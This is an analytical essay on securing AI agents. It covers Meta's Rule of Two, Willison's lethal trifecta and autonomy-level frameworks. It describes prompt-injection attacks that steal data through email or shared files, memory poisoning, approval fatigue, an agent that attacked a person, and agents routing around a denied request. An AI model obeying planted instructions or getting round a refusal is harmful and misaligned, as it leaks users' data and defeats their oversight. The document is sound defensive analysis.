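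### Kirin, a precedent from phones

In 2009, an Android phone listed the permissions an app wanted before installing it, and the owner had to accept them all or go without the app. Most entries looked ordinary, since a voice recorder needs the microphone and a weather app needs the internet. William Enck, Machigar Ongtang and Patrick McDaniel, in *On Lightweight Mobile Phone Application Certification* (2009), proposed Kirin, a program that would check the list for dangerous combinations.

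Kirin's designers started from a harm and worked back to the permissions an app would need to cause it. To eavesdrop on phone calls, an app has to detect that a call has begun, record the sound and send the recording to someone. An app fails Kirin's check if it requests the permissions for all three. The table shows this rule and three others.

| An app must not be able to | Harm the rule is meant to prevent |
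|---|---|
| Read the phone's call state, record audio and use the internet | Recording calls and sending them to someone |
| Get the phone's precise location, use the internet and start whenever the phone does | Tracking the owner all day |
| Receive text messages and edit stored ones | Hiding or altering incoming messages |
| Send text messages and edit stored ones | Sending messages and deleting the evidence |

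An app breaks a rule if it requests every permission the rule lists, so requesting more permissions can never make an app comply with a rule. Each list is in effect a minimal unsafe set that a person has written down in advance. Not all nine rules concern combinations, since one forbids a single debugging permission that ordinary apps don't need.

Enck and colleagues tested the rules on 311 of the most popular apps in Google's app store, and about 97% passed. Of the ten that broke a rule, five had dangerous functions and five had a reasonable use for the forbidden combination, so a phone that blocked all ten would have blocked some good apps. The trial doesn't show how much malicious software the rules would miss, because the researchers tested popular apps rather than known malware.

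Kirin checks one app at a time, so two apps from the same maker could split a forbidden set of permissions and share the results. Its rules are also aimed at malicious app makers, but a stranger can redirect an AI agent even when its maker and user are both honest.

### The lethal trifecta

A stranger can redirect an agent through prompt injection, which means putting instructions in material the agent reads. A language model receives its user's request and the documents it reads as one sequence of text, and it can't reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from those it shouldn't. The software developer Simon Willison named prompt injection after a similar weakness in databases.

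Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned users about agents that combine:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out.

An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent reads untrusted content, has access to private data, and can communicate externally. Without untrusted content, the attacker's instructions never reach the model, and without private data there is nothing to steal. If the agent can't communicate externally, it may follow the instructions and collect the data, but it can't send the data to the attacker.

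The three properties are hard to separate because many tools have more than one. A tool that reads email gives an agent both private data and untrusted content, since anyone can email the user. Willison describes a GitHub connector that had all three, because it could read public comments, read private code and publish changes. External communication also includes more than sending messages, since an agent can pass on data by loading an image from a web address that contains it.

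Companies have usually fixed such flaws in their own products by blocking the route through which data could leave. However, users increasingly assemble their own sets of tools, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents. The maker of a calendar tool cannot know which other tools a user will connect, so only the user, or whoever sets up the agent, can check the combination.

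Willison doubts that detecting malicious text can replace restricting the tools, because an attacker can keep rewording the instructions and a filter that stops 95% of attacks is a failure by the standards of web security. Willison (2025), in the blog series *Prompt injection*, reports good evidence for this view from *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks. In the original reports, almost no attacks had succeeded against most of these defences. When the researchers let the attacks adapt to each defence, over 90% succeeded against most of them. In a separate contest, about 500 people competing for $20,000 defeated every defence they faced.

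### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule, and also borrows from a similarly named rule for programmers who work on the Chrome browser. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data;
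- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the model, such as a file, a booking or a security setting. Adding this to C extends the trifecta to attacks other than theft, such as getting the agent to delete a company's records.

An agent that needs all three in one session may have them, but Meta requires supervision, either by a human who approves its actions or through "another reliable means of validation".

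The "two" refers to the number of properties an agent has, not the number of permissions. A permission can give the agent any of the properties A, B and C, and each property counts once even if several permissions provide it. The agent needs supervision if its permissions together give it all three. An agent with thirty tools might have only two properties, while one with ordinary access to a single email account has all three.

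Permission to read the project folder gives the building manager's agent property B, because the budget is confidential. Permission to write files and permission to send email each give it property C. If the manager wrote everything in the folder, the agent has only two properties, B and C, and may send the monthly report unsupervised.

But the folder also contains the contractors' timesheets, and a contractor could put instructions to the agent in one of them. Reading the folder therefore also adds A, which raises the count from two to three, so the manager should approve each email before it goes out. A single outside document is enough to cause this, even if nobody changes the agent's permissions.

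### Email-Bot and its three permitted pairs

Meta illustrates the rule with an invented assistant called Email-Bot. It summarises new messages from various senders (A), looks through the existing inbox for context (B) and sends replies (C). An attacker sends the user a spam message with instructions to gather and forward private emails. The developer can stop the attack by removing any one of the three properties.

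| Pair kept | Restriction | Why the attack fails | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | The bot reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends | The instructions never reach the model | Summaries of mail from anyone else |
| A and C | The bot has no sensitive data or systems, for example because it runs in a test environment | There is nothing of value to send | Help with the real inbox |
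| A and B | The bot sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | The private emails do not reach the attacker | Unchecked replies to new contacts |

Keeping B and C is less secure than it looks if the developer checks only who sent each message, because a friend might forward a newsletter that someone else wrote. For a coding agent with the same pair, Meta suggests filtering material by its authors, which would handle forwarded text better.

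Keeping A and C protects the user's data, but an email assistant limited to that pair can do very little. The pair is better suited to other jobs, such as Meta's example of a research assistant that browses the web and fills in forms using a browser that isn't logged in to any of the user's accounts.

For most people's email, A and B is the practical choice. This example also shows that the number of properties counted can depend on how the bot is described. If a person checks every draft, one developer could say that Email-Bot has lost property C, and another that it has all three properties under supervision. The bot is the same in both descriptions, and the check before the message is sent protects the user.

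Meta gives the same pair to a travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's private details. The assistant must get confirmation before making a reservation or paying a deposit. It may open web addresses from trusted sources but not ones it has constructed itself, because it could put the user's details in them.

### Why the session is the unit

Meta defines a session as starting with a fresh context window, which is the text the model takes into account when it chooses its next step. Text that enters the window early can affect everything the agent does later. An agent might read a hostile web page at its second step, open a confidential file at its tenth and send an email at its fortieth. Each step uses only one property, so checking each step on its own would find nothing wrong.

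Counting over the agent's whole lifetime would be too strict. An agent that read the news on Monday and worked on the company's accounts on Tuesday would break the rule, even if nothing from Monday remained in its input on Tuesday.

Judging permissions session by session is sound only if untrusted text does not carry over into later sessions. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body for developers of advanced AI, warns that an agent can store malicious instructions in its memory and act on them much later. An agent that keeps notes between sessions, as OpenClaw does, should therefore distrust any note it wrote after reading untrusted material. Otherwise the agent can have only two properties in each session and still complete an attack over several days.

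### Switching from one pair to another

An agent can also change pairs during a session. In Meta's example, it starts with A and C so that it can use the internet. It then makes a one-way switch to A and B, losing the ability to communicate when it gains access to internal systems.

Meta allows this session, even though the agent has had all three properties by the end, because the attack has to run in order, from untrusted input to sensitive access to outside action. The agent could communicate before it had seen anything sensitive, but it could no longer send anything out once it could see the internal systems.

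Meta leaves developers to work out which other switches are safe. Six are possible, and since the model still has everything it has read so far, only the two that end in A and B are:

- From A and C to A and B, the agent loses its means of acting before it sees anything sensitive.
- From B and C to A and B, it loses its means of acting before it reads anything untrusted.
- From A and C to B and C, it stops reading untrusted material, but earlier instructions may still influence it.
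- From B and C to A and C, it loses access to the private data but can still send what it has already read.
- From A and B to either other pair, it regains the ability to act after reading both hostile instructions and private data.

The switch must also remove all of C. Meta's example covers only communication, but an agent that can still edit the internal systems could damage them on an attacker's instructions. The agent then needs a new session or a person's approval to act again.

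### Is untrusted input with the power to act already harmful?

Willison welcomed the Rule of Two because it covers more than data theft, but soon objected that Meta's original diagram labelled every pair "safe", including A and C. An agent with both can read hostile text and change things, so it may do harm without access to anything private. Willison noted that making an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

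Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system as well as private data. An agent without B can write and communicate freely, "but not with any systems that matter" to the security of its user. It might work in a sandbox, closed off from the systems people rely on. Meta also changed the pairs' label from "safe" to "lower risk".

The reply answers the objection but makes the rule less simple. If B includes every system that matters, an agent that can send email from its user's account has both B and C, even if it can't read any private messages. If it also takes untrusted input, it has all three. In practice the rule becomes stricter than its name suggests, because an agent that reads untrusted text needs supervision before it does anything that matters to its user.

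It also doesn't cover harm to people other than the agent's user. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh worked from an isolated machine with its own accounts, so it arguably had only A and C. Nobody has shown that prompt injection played a part in that case, but an agent with the same access could follow an outsider's instructions to attack a stranger without touching any system that matters to its user.

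### What the rule leaves out

Meta lists several problems that the rule does not address, including agents' own mistakes, false statements by the model, excessive privileges, the spread of spam and help an agent might give an attacker. Prompt injection can have lesser effects even when an agent follows the rule, such as false information in its answer. An agent with A and B might tell the user that a supplier's bank details have changed, and the user might then pay the wrong account.

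The largest gap in the Rule of Two is that it doesn't prevent an agent's mistakes. Meta's coding agent has B and C so that it can change parts of a company's live systems with as little human intervention as possible. It could misunderstand a request and delete a database without breaking the rule. Meta therefore presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, the older principle of giving a program only the access its task requires.

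A third difficulty is that an approval step stops an attack only if the person notices that something is wrong. Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly, and the Frontier Model Forum worries that approvals which users "passively click through" may create an illusion of oversight. After approving forty correct emails in a row, the building manager may only glance at the next one.

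Developers can respond by asking for approval less often and showing more detail in each request. If a request names the recipient and lists the files quoted in the message, the manager can check them. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to decide. A very low rejection rate can mean that people are approving requests without checking them, or that the agent is usually right. Occasionally inserting a harmless wrong request would be a better test of whether people are checking.

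Meta hopes that AI "oversight agents" will eventually do some of the checking, because asking a human is disruptive or ineffective for some agents that work in the background. This would solve reviewer fatigue, but safety would again depend on detecting attacks. An overseer that reads the hostile text may also follow its instructions, and the defences that failed in *The Attacker Moves Second* included models trained to recognise attacks. An overseer that sees only the proposed action, not the text that led to it, should be harder to mislead.

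### How the guidance of 2026 treats combinations

The Rule of Two is advice from one company, Meta. In its brief of 3 June 2026, the Frontier Model Forum calls the lethal trifecta a useful framework and cites Meta's rule as "one proposed mitigation", but adopts no combination rule itself. The Forum says that keeping the three properties apart may help in higher-risk uses, and asks those who deploy agents to weigh this against usability.

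The Forum also describes the proposal as prohibiting an agent from having all three parts of the trifecta, whereas Meta permits the full set under supervision. The trifecta includes external communication but not changes of state, so an agent that reads strangers' messages and can delete company records, but cannot send anything out, would pass the Forum's version and fail Meta's.

The Frontier Model Forum also describes a more precise alternative called CaMeL. It converts the user's request into a restricted computer program and tracks where each piece of data came from as the program runs. Fixed rules determine what the program may do with that data. CaMeL could let the building manager's agent use figures from a contractor's timesheet in the report but stop it from sending the report to an address that appeared in the timesheet. The Rule of Two can't separate these two cases because it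 is based on what the agent can read and do, not on which data goes where. However, someone has to write the rules for CaMeL, while a developer can apply the Rule of Two by answering three questions.

Cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom also released joint guidance on adopting AI agents on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). The version on the Australian Cyber Security Centre's website includes risks from "system components, integrations and downstream use" in its scope.

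Singapore's framework, whose current version dates from 20 May 2026, is more detailed. IMDA lists factors that make an agent riskier, including access to sensitive data, exposure to external systems and the ability to modify data as well as read it. These correspond closely to B, A and C, but IMDA treats them as separate entries in a risk assessment. It says that factors can combine to make a system more complex and less predictable, and it recommends "taint tracing", or mapping how untrusted data could move through a system. The main text does not list any set of permissions that an agent must not have together.

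The two approaches could lead to different decisions about the building manager's agent. A reviewer using IMDA's factors might judge the budget moderately sensitive, the contractors fairly trustworthy and the email tool acceptable, and let the agent run unsupervised. The Rule of Two requires supervision even if each risk seems modest. But IMDA's factors include how much error a task can tolerate and whether an action can be undone, so a reviewer using them could catch the risk of the coding agent deleting a database by mistake.

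Some companies in IMDA's case studies already separate the properties. Stability Solutions, a data company, lets its internal agents share information from across the business. When it built an agent to answer questions from outsiders, it restricted both A and B by giving the agent a selected set of data and having employees check messages before the agent saw them.

Terminal 3, which makes privacy software, keeps salaries and bank details away from its payroll agent. The agent handles only reference codes, while protected hardware does the calculations and blocks anything outside the human resources director's limits for the month, which include a ceiling on the total payment. Hostile text could not make the agent reveal a salary it has never received. On Ayzenberg's reading, the agent still has B because paying staff involves a sensitive system, so the payment ceiling matters as much as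 the hidden data.

IMDA also recommends using OpenClaw to build several agents with narrow roles instead of one "all-powerful" agent. This helps only if the agents stay separate. If one agent reads strangers' messages and passes its summaries to another that has the company's files and an email account, the pair has all three properties, just as two phone apps can split a forbidden set of permissions between them. IMDA recommends restricting shared memory and having agents exchange structured data, which leaves less room for hidden instructions than free text.

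### Exposure to outsiders and independence

The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two measure how badly an outsider could misuse an agent, not how independently the agent works. Under the Rule of Two, Meta's coding agent may plan its own work and change live systems all night without supervision, as long as everything it reads comes from trusted authors. An assistant that answers one customer email a day from a fixed template needs supervision if it can also read the company's files, even though it decides almost nothing for itself.

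The building manager's agent also doesn't become more independent when a contractor's timesheet takes it from two of the rule's properties to three. It still follows the same monthly instruction and has the same freedom to choose its own steps.

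## Agent autonomy as the role left to the human

The building manager's agent would be more autonomous if it left the manager with less to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. The paper distinguishes autonomy from performance and from "agency", which depends on the agent's tools. An agent that runs in the background all day without supervision but can only use a calculator has more autonomy and less agency than one that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback.

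On this view, developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has. Feng and colleagues describe how one agent would work at five levels of autonomy, with the same model, tools, computer and request at each level. Each level is named after the user's role.

### The example agent at five levels

The table applies the five levels to the manager's monthly report. In every row, the agent has permission to read and write files in the project folder and to send email.

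| Level and user's role | Who starts and plans the work | Who approves and checks file writes | Who approves and checks the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1: Operator | The manager plans the report and asks for each piece of work | The manager requests or accepts each write and reads the result | The manager reads the message and tells the agent to send it |
| L2: Collaborator | The manager and the agent agree on a plan and divide the work | Each writes a share, and the manager can edit the agent's share or take over | Whichever of them has this job in the plan, though the manager can take it back |
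| L3: Consultant | The manager gives the instruction, and the agent plans and asks for comments | The agent writes, and the manager comments on drafts but doesn't edit them | The agent asks how to present the month's delays, revises the message and sends it |
| L4: Approver | The manager gives the instruction and lists the actions that need approval | The agent writes without asking | The agent waits for the manager to accept the finished message |
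| L5: Observer | The manager gives the instruction | The agent writes without asking | The agent sends without asking, and the manager can read the log afterwards |

At L3 the manager has to give an opinion, while at L4 they only have to say yes or no. At L5 their only control is an emergency off switch. Feng and colleagues think the risks of L5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, because small errors can build up over many steps with nobody to correct them.

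A level describes the whole working relationship, so it doesn't determine who approves a particular action. An L4 agent asks for approval only when an action counts as consequential. If neither the manager nor the developer has listed email as consequential, the agent might send the report without asking. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may have trouble recognising which actions are consequential.

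### Does a new tool change the level?

Suppose the agent could previously use only the folder and then gets permission to send email. Its level stays the same under Feng and colleagues' definition, because the new tool alone doesn't change how much the design involves the manager.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes that outside bodies issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate, and that developers renew them when the agent's tools change. For example, a tool for changing a database creates more situations in which the agent may ask for approval, so adding it can give the user more to do.

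The proposed test fits the definition less well because it measures how much help an agent needs, and a single tool can change that a great deal. An evaluator first runs the agent without help and rates it L5 if it succeeds. If it fails, the evaluator adds approvals, then advice, and so on until the agent succeeds. If the task is to get the report to the client, an agent without email fails on its own, but the same agent with email and no approval step can pass at L5.

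*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the SAE scale more directly and words its levels so that breadth is part of autonomy. At A.1, a system "can conduct a single automated task", and its principal (the person or people it works for) directly oversees everything else. At A.2, it "can conduct a range of automated tasks", and the principal must stay engaged and be ready to take control. An agent that automates a second task moves from A.1 to A.2 by definition.

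Writing the report and sending it by email could count as two tasks, or as one task called monthly reporting, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give no rule for counting tasks.

The framework's autonomy ratings seem to follow supervision more than breadth. AlphaGo, a program that can only play the board game Go, is rated A.3 because it plays without human oversight. A strict count of tasks would have put it at A.1. ChatGPT-3.5 without tools is rated A.2, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools is rated A.3 because it can carry out long sequences of actions without direct supervision. The framework already has a separate scale for breadth, generality, and the effect of tools belongs mainly to another, efficacy. Removing the number of tasks from the autonomy scale would therefore lose no information.

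Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil that gives each agent two levels. The capability level, from C1 to C5, is what the agent can technically do. Calling tools enters at C3, and coordinating several tools to reach an open-ended goal enters at C4. The allowed autonomy level is how much independence the company permits, and its five steps have informal names:

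- **Hands on:** a person does the task and calls the agent for parts of it.
- **Instructions on:** the agent gives advice, and a person carries it out.
- **Eyes on:** the agent acts under supervision.
- **Mind on:** people set the goal and limits but don't approve individual actions.
- **Mind off:** people only set policies.

An agent's capability sets the highest level of autonomy it may be given. Reviewers choose a level at or below that limit based on the risk, whether the agent's actions are reversible, and who would be accountable. For example, ExxonMobil's system for finding and repairing gaps in drilling data is rated C4, which would allow "mind on", but the company runs it at "eyes on" because a careless repair could corrupt other data. A C3 system that helps engineers with about 20,000 field reports a year is allowed only to give advice, since a mistake with equipment in a well is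 hard to undo.

Under this framework, an agent's first tool can raise its capability from C2 to C3 if the agent can also plan how to use the tool. Another tool raises its capability further only if the agent can now coordinate its tools towards a broader goal. Neither change automatically raises the level the agent is allowed.

At "eyes on", each action needs a person's approval, a way to reverse it, or some other safeguard. A person can undo file changes if the folder keeps old versions, but can't unsend an email. If the agent sends email, the manager must therefore approve each message, add a safeguard such as a fixed list of recipients, or let the agent operate at "mind on".

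Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, score agents by reading their code, which avoids the cost and risk of running them. They tried the method on ten applications built with AutoGen, a software framework for agents, and rated five attributes separately: the actions an agent can take, its environment, how its steps are organised, when it consults a human, and how easily people can monitor it.

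The score for actions rises from lower to middle when an agent gets preconfigured tools, and to higher when it can run code. Adding email to an agent that already has a file tool doesn't change this score, because both tools are preconfigured. The score for human involvement depends on a different line of code, which sets whether the agent always asks for input, never asks, or asks only about when to stop.

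An agent can score high on one measure of autonomy and low on the other. GPT-Academic can run code but always consults its user, while AutoTx has only preconfigured tools but never consults its user. The three raters agreed fairly well about human involvement (a kappa of 0.65) but poorly about actions (0.30), partly because developers can add tools. The human's role was easier to determine from the code than what the agent could do. However, the human-involvement setting shows when an agent asks but not what it asks about, and a request before every mouse click is very different from one before a payment.

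The table compares the effects of adding a tool and removing an approval step.

| Framework | Adding email to an agent that writes files | Removing the approval before each email |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | No change by definition | Moves towards L5 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.1 to A.2, if email is a second task | Possibly A.3 |
| Zheng and colleagues | No change in allowed level if a person approves each email | "Eyes on" to "mind on", unless another safeguard applies |
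| Cihon and colleagues | No change | Higher autonomy score for human involvement |

A framework can rate autonomy separately from breadth and still account for a new tool. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses Feng and colleagues' five autonomy levels alongside twelve risk scores. Permission to email anyone would give an agent the maximum score for the ways data can leave, which is enough to put it in the highest risk tier, even though its autonomy level could stay the same.

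### When a permission removes a human step

A new permission does change the human's role when it lets the agent take over a step that a person used to do between two tools. Suppose the agent has access only to the folder. Each month it writes the report, and the manager reads it, pastes it into an email and sends it. Moving the report from the file tool to the email tool gives the manager a chance to notice a wrong total before sending it.

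If the agent can send email without approval, the manager no longer has to paste the report or read it. If sending requires approval, the manager no longer has to paste the report but still decides whether the email goes out.

Many permissions don't remove a step from the human's work. If the agent gets permission to draw charts for the report, the manager still reads and sends it. Even permission to send email would leave the manager's role unchanged if an office script already emailed every finished report to the client. A list of permissions isn't enough to determine whether the human's role changes, because it doesn't include who did the work before.

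The step can also come before the agent starts. If the manager used to paste the relevant timesheets into the instruction, they chose what the agent saw. Once the agent has permission to read the whole folder, the manager no longer makes that choice, although they may still read every draft.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working example in software for scientific computing. At its "assist" setting, the agent proposes changes and the user applies them. At the default setting, "approve", the agent applies changes and runs commands itself, but the user must confirm every workflow submission and any action that changes something outside their own project directories. Despite its name, "approve" leaves the user with less to do than "assist", because they no longer make routine edits.

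The developers of PegasusAI Studio require confirmation for writes elsewhere in the user's home directory because the agent could otherwise change its own permission settings. File access is unusually powerful because an agent that can edit the file listing its approval steps can remove the human's role in using every other tool.

A person who no longer handles a step in the middle of a task may still have work at the start or the end. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, identifies four kinds of oversight: setting controls in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. People made about 70% of the decisions about what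 to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, and each instruction led to about ten actions by the agent.

Later review can't replace every approval, though. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that the effects of a coding agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces. Similarly, the manager could read the finished report closely without learning that the agent had also emailed it to a contractor.

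### How often people approve

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for approval by default before it changed files or ran commands. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), published in March. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, has almost the same rate. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that in a one-week sample, 15.8% of tool calls led to a permission request and users accepted 97.1% of these, so they refused about one tool call in 220. In 13.4% of sessions, users had turned the requests off from the start.

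People also turn approvals off more often as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but some interruptions are not supervision. In 17% of cases, people interrupted because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and in 7% they already had enough help to continue alone.

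The same report covers nearly a million tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Claude. About 73% appeared to involve a human in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic couldn't see what checks its customers carried out afterwards. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is emailing a customer, so the manager's monthly report would also count as irreversible.

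Companies are now letting other models approve many of an agent's actions. In August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default in Claude Code, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that a second model reviews actions "instead of you". The second model doesn't review some actions, such as edits inside the project folder, which users can check later through version control.

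If the reviewing model blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. This is close to Feng and colleagues' L4, where the agent involves its user when it gets stuck. But the user no longer decides on most actions that once needed their approval.

### Does a routine approval still count as a human role?

An approval rate of 97% may only mean that most requests are harmless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study with software practitioners, suggests other explanations by linking repeated approval to habit, fatigue and the need to keep work moving, which may have little to do with growing trust.

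To find out whether people check requests, Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Claude Code's users refuse 3% of requests, and someone who refused that share at random would catch 3% of the dangerous ones.

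The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose files were at risk. Anthropic also used the results to justify a change to its own product. Even so, the gap is large, and the decline over a session is what one would expect from approval fatigue.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests for individual actions. Some of those rejections are probably about taste rather than safety, but they show that people don't accept everything an agent proposes. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites earlier security research that found people's permission decisions often depend on the context.

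Whether a routine approval counts as a human role depends first on whether "role" refers to the system's design or the person's behaviour. Feng and colleagues define autonomy by design, so an agent that waits for the manager's approval remains at L4 even if the manager has stopped reading the messages. Under J3016, inattentive drivers likewise neglect their role but still have it. This is sensible for assigning a level, because an agent's autonomy shouldn't change whenever its user gets tired. However, it allows an agent to formally meet the Rule of Two's supervision requirement with very little actual checking.

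A badly designed approval step is different, because even an attentive person can't judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and file systems and finds uninformative approval requests in 31 of them. One request showed only a short command to run a setup script, which looked routine but could do anything the script contained. The person could click "accept" or "refuse" but had no basis for choosing, so the human role was arguably only nominal.

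A refusal must also prevent the outcome the person objected to. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents often look for another route after a person denies a request. If the manager refuses an email because the client shouldn't see the budget yet, and the agent then saves the budget to a folder the client can open, the manager has blocked the email but the client can still see the budget.

Asking people whether they still check an agent's work won't reliably show whether they do. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports from a study of 12 people that users could describe having paid less attention to an agent but might not notice it while it was happening.

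These findings come mostly from people who answer many requests a day, often while trying to finish something else. The building manager approves one finished message a month, which is closer to reviewing a plan than to approving a fiftieth command in one afternoon. If the agent also asked before opening each file, the manager would have more to approve and would probably pay less attention to the message.

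## Whether the driving rule carries over to agent permissions

The argument for applying the driving rule to agents has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An automation level records which parts of a task the machine performs.
2. Engaging a second feature hands a further part to the machine.
3. An agent's work divides into parts in the same way as driving.
4. Each permission hands one of those parts to the agent.
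5. Therefore, several permissions together give an agent more autonomy than any one of them alone.

The two premises about agents have bigger problems than the two about cars, which need only small corrections. The claim that each permission hands over a part is false as stated.

### Does a level record which parts the machine performs?

Some automation levels differ in other ways. Levels 3 and 4 differ in who provides the fallback, and Levels 4 and 5 differ in where the system works. SAE International acknowledges in J3016 that a system's role and its operating conditions are independent, and that the standard combines them in one scale for simplicity.

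This objection doesn't affect the combination of adaptive cruise control and lane centering. Levels 0 to 2 differ only in how much of the car's motion the system controls. But anyone who copied all six levels for agents would also copy the mixture of roles and conditions.

The argument's premises are also about automation, while its conclusion is about autonomy. SAE International avoids the word "autonomous", partly because even the most advanced driving systems obey their users' commands and so do not govern themselves. The change of word matters little if autonomy means working without human involvement. When a car's system takes over a task, the driver no longer does it, so more automation leaves the driver less to do, but it is less clear that the same is true of agents and their users.

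### Does a second feature hand over a further part?

Adding a second feature that controls speed doesn't automate any more of the driving, so the premise should refer to a feature that performs a part of the driving that no engaged feature already performs.

J3016 distinguishes performing a subtask from supervising it. This answers another possible objection, that a Level 2 driver never really hands over the steering because they have to supervise and correct it. With lane centering engaged, the driver watches the steering but does not steer, and the standard counts that as a change in the driver's role. The premise holds once it is corrected for duplicate features.

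### Does an agent's work divide into parts?

J3016 can list the parts of driving because it covers only some of them. It uses a scheme that J. A. Michon published in 1985, which divides driving into three kinds of effort:

- **Strategic:** deciding whether, when and where to go, and by what route.
- **Tactical:** manoeuvring in traffic, such as deciding when to overtake.
- **Operational:** split-second corrections to steering and speed.

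The dynamic driving task (DDT) includes tactical and operational effort but not strategic effort. SAE International recognises that software may choose the timing, routes and destinations for a fleet of driverless taxis, but these choices don't affect the automation level.

Agents' tasks are open-ended, and agents often make the strategic choices. The building manager decides to have a monthly report, but the agent decides which files matter and how to describe a delay. The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh says the agent itself chose to write about him. An agent scale that left out strategy would rate an agent that writes assigned reports the same as one that decides which reports a company needs.

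Agents also lack an obvious equivalent of the operational design domain. In VentureBeat's *We keep talking about AI agents*, Sean Falconer praises J3016 for dividing responsibility between human and machine under stated conditions, such as divided highways in clear weather. But Falconer points out that the "road" for an agent is the whole internet, where websites can change overnight. Falconer advises giving agents bounded problems, with a limited set of tools, data sources and actions.

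The best reply to these objections is that a particular job can have a list of parts even if agents' work in general does not. The monthly report has four:

1. Writing the report and saving it in the folder.
2. Accepting the saved file.
3. Putting the report into an email and sending it.
4. Accepting the email before it goes out.

The manager can use this list to compare the same job before and after a change in permissions. Someone else might divide the job into ten parts, but the comparison would still show which tasks the manager no longer had to do. The list can't be used to compare this agent with one that books flights. The premise is therefore true of a job that someone has described in advance, but there is no general list of agent tasks like the one for driving.

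### What "Level 2" means on agent scales

Several people have adapted the SAE scale to agents anyway. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel defend the idea, arguing that rules which ignore degrees of autonomy could treat very different agents alike, obstructing some unnecessarily and leaving others with too little oversight.

Reavis (2026) makes a similar case in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, written for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. J3016 gave carmakers, insurers and regulators a shared vocabulary, and controls can become stricter as the level rises. By contrast, "AI agent" can mean a chatbot that drafts replies for a human to check or a system that changes live software unsupervised. Reavis proposes six levels, but says it is uncertain whether the idea is worth developing.

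A third attempt, *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026), warns that the transfer from J3016 "is not mechanical". It replaces the operational design domain with the range of situations in which a policy is valid, and a car's safe stop with a return to an earlier stable state. Such a return would work for the project folder if the folder kept old versions of files, but not for an email that had already reached the client.

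The adaptations disagree about what the second level is:

| Scale | What the second level means |
|---|---|
| SAE International | The system steers and controls speed, and the driver supervises |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | The agent performs a range of tasks, and its principal stays engaged |
| Reavis | A human approves a plan, and the agent carries out its steps without further approval |
| *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* | The system recommends actions from a fixed list, and a human decides whether to carry them out |

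Only Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's agent scale still lets a system reach the second level by doing more kinds of things. On the other two scales, the level depends on what a human decides, so adding a tool would not by itself raise it. An agent that can write files and send email, with a human approving every action, could be at the second level for Kasirzadeh and Gabriel but would be at Level 1 for Reavis. People would learn very little from the label "Level 2 agent" unless they knew which scale was meant.

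*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and measures, reports that most evaluations of agents' autonomy, including Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, rely on capability benchmarks. This further complicates the comparison with driving, because a benchmark score shows whether an agent can finish a task, whereas J3016 assigns levels according to what the maker intends the driver to do.

### Does a permission hand over a part?

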